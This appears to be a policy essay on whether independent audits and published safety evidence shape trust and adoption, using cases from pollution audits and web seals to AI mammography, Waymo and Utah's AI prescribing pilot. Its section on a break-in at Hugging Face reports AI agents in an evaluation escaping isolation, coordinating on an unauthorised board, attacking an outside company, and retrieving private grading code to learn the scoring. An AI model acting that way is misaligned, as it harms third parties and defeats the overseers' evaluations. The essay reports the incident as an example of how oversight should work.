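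The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the experiment, the engineers made surprise visits to a sample of these factories too. Auditors had reported that 93% of them met the legal limit for airborne particles, but only 41% of the engineers' readings did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

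The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on more honest firms taking over the work.

The results for all pollutants together show how much a pass was worth:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
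| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that a reported pass was true | about 66% | about 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit. A regulator who knew that 56% of readings complied would have learned little from a pass under the old rules, but a pass under the new rules was about as informative as one from the strict auditor in the earlier hospital example.

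About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also emitting less pollution than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group inflate the 0.21 estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

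Duflo and colleagues cannot say which rule mattered most, because they introduced most of them together. They doubted that each would work alone. An auditor on a flat fee, for instance, might still underreport a factory's pollution if the factory could choose whether to rehire him. The bonus for accuracy came a year later, and auditors reported sharply higher pollution as soon as it began. This suggests the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

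Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance. Strobl and Xia compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Yet in 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

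### The website seal that bad sites wanted

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from an organisation called TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that had the seal with other popular sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address, counted the messages that followed, and checked the site's downloads for spyware. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

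Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 2.5% of popular sites without one. Signing up to one certified site brought 485 emails a week. Certified sites were also worse among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, so the gap wasn't just because they were more complex. Still, a visitor who trusted the seal would usually have been right, since about 95% of certified sites were fine.

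A lax seal can attract the wrong sites. In a hypothetical case, a seal costs $5,000 a year and brings a site 4,000 more sign-ups. An honest site earns $1 from each sign-up, so it would gain $4,000, less than the seal costs. A site that also sells the addresses to spammers earns $3 from each, so it would gain $12,000 and be the only one of the two to buy the seal.

Now suppose the organisation behind the seal checks applicants properly, rejecting 80% of spammers but keeping their fees. People trust the seal more, so it brings in 8,000 sign-ups. The honest site gains $8,000 and buys the seal. The spammer would earn $24,000 with the seal but has only a one-in-five chance of getting it, so applying is worth $4,800 on average, which is less than the fee. Stricter checks therefore deter some bad sites from applying.

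TRUSTe's enforcement was light. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certificates in ten years. It also received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a site to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's findings, saying that about 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Both accounts could be accurate, because TRUSTe mainly checked privacy policies and did not limit how much email a site could send. A certified site could therefore follow its privacy policy and still send visitors more email than they wanted.

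A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required sites to have a good record of handling complaints. About 1% of the sites with its privacy seal (3 of 287) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it, but the numbers are small enough for the difference to be chance. Like TRUSTe, BBBOnLine charged the sites it certified, so a check can be better than TRUSTe's even when the seller pays for it. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, it issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

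Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because some users were slow to learn or naive. Its early members included respected companies, whose reputations may have helped the worse companies that joined later. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are less certain than the main result because Edelman judged past members by how their sites behaved later.

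Seals probably affected what people bought. Edelman cites a study of price-comparison websites in which sellers with seals could charge more without losing customers.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a television station in Los Angeles showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks, the county decided that restaurants must display a grade from their latest hygiene inspection in the window, though individual cities could choose whether to make this compulsory. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, reported three effects:

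- Hygiene scores rose by about 5%.
- Customers began to respond to hygiene. Before the grades, a restaurant's score had made no difference to its revenue, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B.
- The number of people in hospital with foodborne illness fell by 20%.

The effect on illness mattered because inspectors might have raised scores simply by becoming more lenient. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and that the illness finding was cited in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

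Ho and colleagues think hospital admissions fell because an egg-borne salmonella outbreak was ending, rather than because of the grades. Jin and Leslie had compared admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected records going back to 1983 and found that a huge outbreak had struck Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Much of it seems to have come from a single egg ranch, and cases were already falling when grading began. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the rest of the state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

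Two checks support this explanation. Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if restaurants there had just introduced grades, they found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a clear decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant difference from the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region.

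Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible because the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, illness had been falling since 1994, and the supposed effect appeared everywhere in the first three months of 1998. Jin and Leslie's own data also show that restaurants in Los Angeles County spent about 85% of their days in those months without a grade card, because inspectors had not yet reached them. Even if owners cleaned up before the inspectors came, Los Angeles should have improved more than its neighbours.

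The egg explanation is much more convincing, but it doesn't show that grades have no health benefit. As Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted in an earlier version of their paper, a few outbreaks cause most hospital admissions for foodborne illness, so better methods could still fail to detect a substantial benefit.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on hygiene scores and revenue, and the effect on revenue is still good evidence that people respond to published checks. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of hygiene scores on Yelp in San Francisco, found a similar response. When Yelp displayed the scores, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. An explicit warning on the worst restaurants reduced intentions to buy by a further 9%, and restaurants with a warning became less likely to receive another.

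Grades can also lose their meaning if nearly every restaurant gets a top score. NBC 7 San Diego found that 96.4% of inspections in Los Angeles County and 99.2% in San Diego County resulted in a score of 90 or above, compared with 57.5% in Santa Clara County. These counties use different scoring rules, so the figures don't show which county has cleaner kitchens.

### Aviation rules and the growth of flying

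Supporters of AI audits often cite aviation as an industry that grew because safety rules made people willing to fly. The US Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the federal government to license pilots and certify aircraft. US airlines carried roughly 6,000 passengers that year and more than 170,000 in 1929.

But it is hard to tell how much of this growth came from the law. Aircraft were improving, the Post Office was paying airlines to carry mail, and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic had made aviation very popular. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar places that had similar aircraft but adopted safety rules at different times.

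Oversight can also increase use by improving the product. Drug regulators, for example, require trials that keep some useless or dangerous medicines off the market. If people then take more medicine, they may be responding to the regulator's approval or to the better medicine. Which of these it is makes little difference to a patient, but it matters for AI systems that are already safe, because oversight could speed their adoption only by providing evidence of their safety.

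The restaurant study comes closer to isolating the effect of information because restaurants received their grades at different times. But the 5% revenue gap between A and B restaurants could mean that customers switched restaurants without eating out more often. The fall in interest in low-scoring restaurants on Yelp has the same limitation. Both results suggest that published checks help people choose between sellers, but neither shows that checks make the whole market grow.

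### How an unsafe aircraft passed

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because the single sensor it relied on gave false readings.

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, as US law allowed. An international review in 2019 found that the agency knew too little about the software to assess it independently.

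*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. It describes aviation as one where public bodies are heavily involved in designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. It does not measure how well each system works. That matters because a government agency can have the final say on a certificate and still depend on the manufacturer for information, as happened with the 737 MAX.

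After the second 737 MAX crash, trust fell quickly and mostly where it should have. The crashes hurt trust in the aircraft and the people who had approved it, but did not turn the public against flying. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days, and the FAA kept it out of service for about 20 months. European regulators carried out their own review instead of relying on the FAA's. Air travel as a whole continued to grow in 2019.

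Plane crashes are hard to hide, and independent investigators publish their causes. Visitors to a website with a TRUSTe seal had no comparable source of information. Someone who started receiving spam might never learn which site had sold her address, so she had little reason to stop trusting the seal.

### What separates the cases, and what AI lacks

The cases differ in who controls the check and in how easily outsiders can find out that it was wrong:

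| Case | Who chose and paid the checkers | How outsiders could find errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | Rarely possible | About two-thirds of violations passed |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers chose; a central fund paid | Surprise repeat readings | About one in seven violations passed |
| TRUSTe seal | The website | Rarely possible | Certified sites were worse than others |
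| Los Angeles grades | The county | Later inspections | Customers responded; the health benefit is unproven |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, with much of the work done by Boeing's staff | Crashes and public investigations | An unsafe aircraft passed, and regulators then grounded it |

Payment is only part of the problem. If a company can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is small. An auditor who risks losing money or a licence over a false report has a reason to be strict, but only if someone is likely to discover it. Gujarat had severe penalties for false reports before the experiment, but they achieved little because hardly anyone checked the readings.

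Some outside testers of frontier AI, such as AISI and Transluce, take no money from the companies they test, unlike Gujarat's old auditors. But Brundage and colleagues note that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A tester who could lose access by being too critical has some of the same incentives as an auditor who could lose a client.

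AI also has no routine equivalent of Gujarat's surprise readings. Brundage and colleagues recommend an official body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Such a body could repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests and publish how often the results matched. Buyers could then tell strict auditors from lax ones, which visitors to certified websites could not easily do.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI than in the Gujarat experiment, which involved dozens of audit firms. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and they have few developers to test, so they may become close to those developers however they are assigned. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with few companies and severe, uncertain risks. They recommend that public bodies also run the most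 safety-critical tests of AI models. Without enough expertise and access, government testers would still depend on the developer, as the FAA did.

Measurement is the hardest condition for AI to meet. Engineers in Gujarat could return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant again. A second team could likewise recheck a medical program's error rate, or how long experts need to break a chatbot's safeguards. It could also repeat a test for a rare catastrophic ability and confirm that the first team reported its results honestly. But if both teams used the same inadequate test, they could agree and still miss the danger.

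## AI products whose safety evidence met regulators and the public

Breast screening is one of the few uses of AI where researchers can count what a system misses as well as what it finds, because doctors usually find missed cancers later and cancer registries record them. Screening is therefore an unusually favourable case for the argument that good evidence leads to adoption.

### The Swedish screening trial

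Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

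| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society paid for the trial.

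The main test, shown in the last row of the table, was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and the researchers had decided beforehand that AI must not raise their number by more than 20%. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the AI narrowly passed, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces these cancers.

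The figures imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than standard screening (338 against 262). Yet only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening (82 against 93). AI probably found some of the other 65 a year or two before the next screening would have. Others might never have harmed anyone, and finding those does more harm than good. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks that finding most of the extra cancers was a real benefit because they were small but invasive. Results from the next round of screening would help to settle this.

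### Which screening programmes changed

Some programmes had adopted AI before any results from the trial came out. Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, introduced a similar system in November 2021, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. The Danish evidence came after adoption, when researchers compared about 60,000 women screened before the change with about 58,000 screened after it. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI period had one more cancer detected per 1,000 women and about a third less reading work.

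The trial's influence is clearest in Sweden, though it was slow even there. The first results, in 2023, covered 80,033 women, with 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical work, notes that this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In September 2024 the advisory council of Region Skåne (2024), which covers Lund and Malmö, concluded that one radiologist with AI could match two without it. It also found that the change would not save money under current conditions but could free radiologists for other work.

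Skåne planned to introduce AI anyway. *AI –stöd vid Mammografi* (Sjödin, 2025), a set of Swedish slides from May 2025, lists it among six of Sweden's 21 regions that planned to do so. The slides open with the trial's results and then mention the shortage of radiologists. When the final results came out in January 2026, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that many regions had already started introducing AI.

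The trial probably helped persuade several Swedish regions to use the software, though more through its early results than its final ones. The regions also had a pressing reason to want it. Lång describes starting as "a rather low bar", since a region mainly has to connect a program to its existing computers. ScreenPoint Medical's *AI can act as your second reader for breast cancer screening programmes* reports that over 60% of screening in Denmark and roughly 25% in Sweden uses Transpara, the program used in the Swedish trial. ScreenPoint sells Transpara, so these figures need independent confirmation.

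Other countries looked at the same evidence and asked for more:

- **Norway** is running two randomised trials of its own, with about 140,000 and 40,000 women, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*. They use Transpara too, and their leader, Solveig Hofvind, is one of the Swedish trial's authors.
- **England** launched a £10 million trial in November 2026, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirmed in early December that recruitment had begun.
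- **Ireland**'s health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).
- **The Valencian Community**, a Spanish region of about five million people, bought a different company's software after its own comparison of sellers, as AuntMinnie's *Spain’s Valencian Community selects Lunit AI software for breast screening program* describes.

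England's caution could delay some cancer diagnoses. If AI helped as much there as in Sweden, it would help find cancer at screening in about 1,400 more women for every million screened. Doctors would find many of these cancers later without AI, so the figure is not an estimate of deaths. England plans to enrol women in its trial until November 2028, and national use would come after that.

A second trial is still justified because the Swedish result concerns one program in one country, and England invites women for screening only every three years, which gives a missed cancer longer to grow. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the English trial's entry in a public registry, describes a plan to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial will use several companies' programs, either as the second reader or to sort mammograms as in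 Sweden. Researchers will also record the cancers found at each woman's next screening, which bears directly on the Swedish puzzle. They count one extra cancer found per 1,000 women as a worthwhile gain, a figure they took from the Swedish trial.

Women's own trust had little to do with this. According to Lund University, women who attend screening notice no difference, because the AI works on their images afterwards. Health officials and radiologists weighed the evidence, as Knowles and Richards would expect.

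The English trial may reveal more about the women themselves. They take part unless they opt out, and the researchers will count how many do and ask some of them why. Few of the surveys and experiments on trust have measured behaviour in this way. A low opt-out rate would be hard to interpret, though, because some women won't read the leaflet. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells those who do that, in tests, the AI was as accurate as a human expert at finding cancer. If the researchers gave half the women a fuller account that included the AI's weaknesses, they could see whether candour affects how many opt out.

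### Waymo's crash record and California's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, draws its safety evidence from a long record of real use. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers.

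If human drivers on similar roads have one such crash every 250,000 miles, they would have had about 1,080 over the same distance, and Waymo's cars about 190. That difference is too large to be luck. But the comparison depends on which drivers Waymo counts as "comparable", and the company has an interest in choosing ones who make its cars look safer. Outsiders can check Waymo's own crash figures, because federal rules have required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021.

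The evidence on deaths is much weaker. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so average drivers would have caused about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even zero deaths over that distance would be only moderate evidence that the cars are less deadly.

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and that there were no collisions. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that by the end of November the company had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

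California's ban and Waymo's crash record concern different contracts, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. The 82% figure supports trust that a Waymo car will not injure people in ordinary traffic. It provides almost no evidence about whether the car will obey a police roadblock or stay out of a closure where people may be working on foot. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public only since late 2025, so most of its miles were probably on slower streets. The regulator appears to have shown calibrated trust by withdrawing permission where the evidence was weak and leaving the cars running where it was strong.

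A week after the ban, Waymo was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, up from the roughly 250,000 a week that its parent company, Alphabet, had reported in April 2025. But Waymo also added cars and cities over that period, and the size of its fleet limits how many rides it can give. The crash figures may have persuaded officials to let it expand, even if no passengers read them.

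#### What a ride can teach a passenger

AAA, the American motoring organisation, found in early 2025 that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier. Most US drivers lived far from any driverless taxi, so they were judging mainly by what they had heard. People who have ridden in one might well be more trusting, but simply comparing them with people who haven't would exaggerate the effect of riding on trust, because the first people to try a driverless taxi are those who were least afraid of it.

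Even if riding does raise trust, passengers can learn very little from it about the risk of injury. Someone who makes two five-mile trips a week would have about a 0.2% chance of an injury crash in a year at the human crash rate assumed above, and about a 0.04% chance in a Waymo car. Either way, she would almost certainly go the year without one, so she would come to trust a car with five times Waymo's crash rate just as readily.

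A rider who trusts Waymo because the car brakes smoothly and finds the address may be right to trust it, but her rides aren't enough evidence that it is safe. Injury crashes are too rare for her to learn from her own rides if she is wrong, so the crash statistics matter even if few people read them. Waymo could test whether the statistics influence customers by showing them in its app to a random half of new customers and comparing how many in each half book a ride.

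### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is extending trust to an AI system in stages it set in advance. On October 5, 2026, a state-approved pilot began letting Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a first for the United States. Oversight loosens as the number of patients grows, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

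The right-hand column below is a standard statistical estimate of what each stage can show. An AI that made a serious error with 3% of patients, for example, would have only about a 5% chance of making none in 100 patients.

| Patients | What a physician does | If nobody has found a serious error, the true rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
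| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The order of the stages makes sense because the physician can prevent harm in the first stage, when least is known about the AI, and mostly detects it later. Utah has also limited the risk by letting the AI choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A 0.6% error rate that might be tolerable for an acne cream would be alarming for a heart drug. The state had previously let another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, an easier task because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

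But 500 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. An AI that made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of reaching the third stage without making one. The weekly sample therefore has to be large enough, and continue for long enough, to catch rare errors that the first two stages missed.

The estimates also assume that the physician notices every error. The physician may miss some, because people in the earlier experiments on explanations often deferred to an AI that sounded competent, and approving one sensible acne prescription after another is dull work. Utah could test this by adding a few deliberately wrong prescriptions to the queue, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated some of the auditors' readings. If the physician approved half of them, a record with no reported errors would be much weaker evidence that the AI is safe.

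A count of patients also doesn't set a standard for how well the AI must perform. If the state hasn't decided how many errors would hold the AI back, the company will be tempted to explain each one away. Utah should also be as ready to return the AI to stage one, especially after the company updates it, as California was to take away Waymo's access to freeways.

The pilot is too new to show whether use will grow. It does show that evidence can lead directly to use, because the AI could not legally have issued these prescriptions without the state's permission. This depends on the regulator's trust, while patients may choose the service simply because it saves them an appointment.

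### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the other cases, the evidence mostly favored the product. In July 2026, however, AI agents from OpenAI harmed an outside company during a cybersecurity evaluation meant to measure the danger they posed. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

In August, METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, not to steal the answers. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* quotes OpenAI's account of a further incident on July 19, in which five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the evaluation's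 settings and retrieved its private grading code.

This is good evidence because a report written to reassure people would hardly have included it. METR gave numbers and a motive, and the findings were specific enough for other companies to check their own tests for the same weaknesses. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

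#### Whether candour helped or hurt trust

Published polls are not enough to answer this question. In October, Johnson (2026) wrote in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to decide in society's interest. But a majority of Americans already had little or no confidence in the companies in February, five months before the break-in. Meanwhile, Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence* reported in August that 24% of Americans use AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn.

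Even a perfectly timed poll couldn't separate any effect of the break-in on people's opinions from that of the investigation. To separate them, researchers could run an experiment in which one group reads a neutral article, a second reads about the break-in and OpenAI's response, and a third reads the same information as the second plus METR's findings. All three groups would then rate their trust in OpenAI, METR and other AI companies.

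The third group would probably trust OpenAI's testing less than the second, and it should, because the investigation showed that OpenAI could not keep its test agents isolated. By O'Neill's standard, an investigation that lowers trust for this reason has succeeded. METR's willingness to publish such findings is also a reason to believe its reassuring ones. The loss of trust will be less welcome to supporters of audits who hoped that outside scrutiny would always help sales.

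The greater risk is that companies won't cooperate with future investigations. METR could hardly have reconstructed the agents' reasoning without OpenAI's records. Whether or not California's lawyers relied on METR's candid report, other companies will have noticed that it came out in August and a lawsuit followed in November. Their lawyers may advise them to keep outsiders away after an accident.

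American aviation law partly solves this problem by keeping crash investigators' official reports out of lawsuits for damages, so airlines have less to fear from helping investigators. The government can also compel an airline to hand over evidence, which METR could not do to OpenAI. A similar rule for AI would have to let courts use the underlying facts, or companies could escape responsibility by disclosing those facts to an investigator first.

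### State laws on audits and disclosure

Three American states are making some of this safety evidence mandatory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares their laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains Illinois's audit requirement.

| Law | In force | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
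| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's own account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, which is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company covered. A fine that size will not deter a company with something serious to hide, though the bad publicity might.

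The Illinois law goes furthest, as the first state law to require outside audits. Experience in other industries suggests that its value will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether anyone checks their work.

The laws also differ in whom they inform. Anyone can read a published framework, while incident reports in California go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymous summaries. Officials may learn a lot from those reports, but a hospital choosing between two companies won't find out which one had the incidents.

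Economists often judge a law by comparing places that have it with places that don't. That will hardly work here, because a developer sells the same model in Illinois and in Ohio. Some other measurements could show by about 2030 whether the laws produce information or paperwork:

- **Bad results.** If every audit ends in a pass, buyers can't use audits to choose between companies, as with San Diego's restaurant scores.
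- **Missed incidents.** Suppose that customers, researchers and victims uncover 20 serious incidents in a year, and the companies had reported only five of them. The reporting rules would then be catching about a quarter of what outsiders could find.
- **Repeat audits.** Random rechecks like those in Gujarat would show whether the auditors' reports are accurate.
- **Changed decisions.** An insurer might charge less after a good audit, or a developer might delay a model because its framework required it. If nobody ever does anything differently, the documents are probably paperwork.

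The last of these is the most informative and the hardest to observe, because companies rarely announce that they nearly released something dangerous. Legislators could require them to list the releases they delayed or changed, and the test result that caused each decision.

### Votes against data centres

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on data centres, another part of the AI industry. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict their construction. Voters sided against the data centres almost every time. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

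Towns hold these votes only where somebody has organised against a project, so the results don't measure national opinion. Even so, opposition is widespread. Ipsos found that 44% of Americans opposed new data centres, though its summary is inconsistent about whether this figure includes people who were only somewhat opposed. Only 27% thought AI data centres would contribute significantly to growth and jobs in their own community.

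Safety tests on AI models have almost no bearing on these complaints. A resident may trust a chatbot exactly as much as it deserves and still object to a burden that its users elsewhere do not bear. Some voters may also have been protesting against AI as a whole, and better evidence about its dangers might influence a few of them.

A different kind of evidence could reach more people. A developer could publish metered figures for its water and electricity use, let an outside engineer check them, and sign a contract that makes it pay if bills rise. Residents could then hold the developer to promises about things they care about. Some would still vote no, because accurate figures would not make water less scarce.
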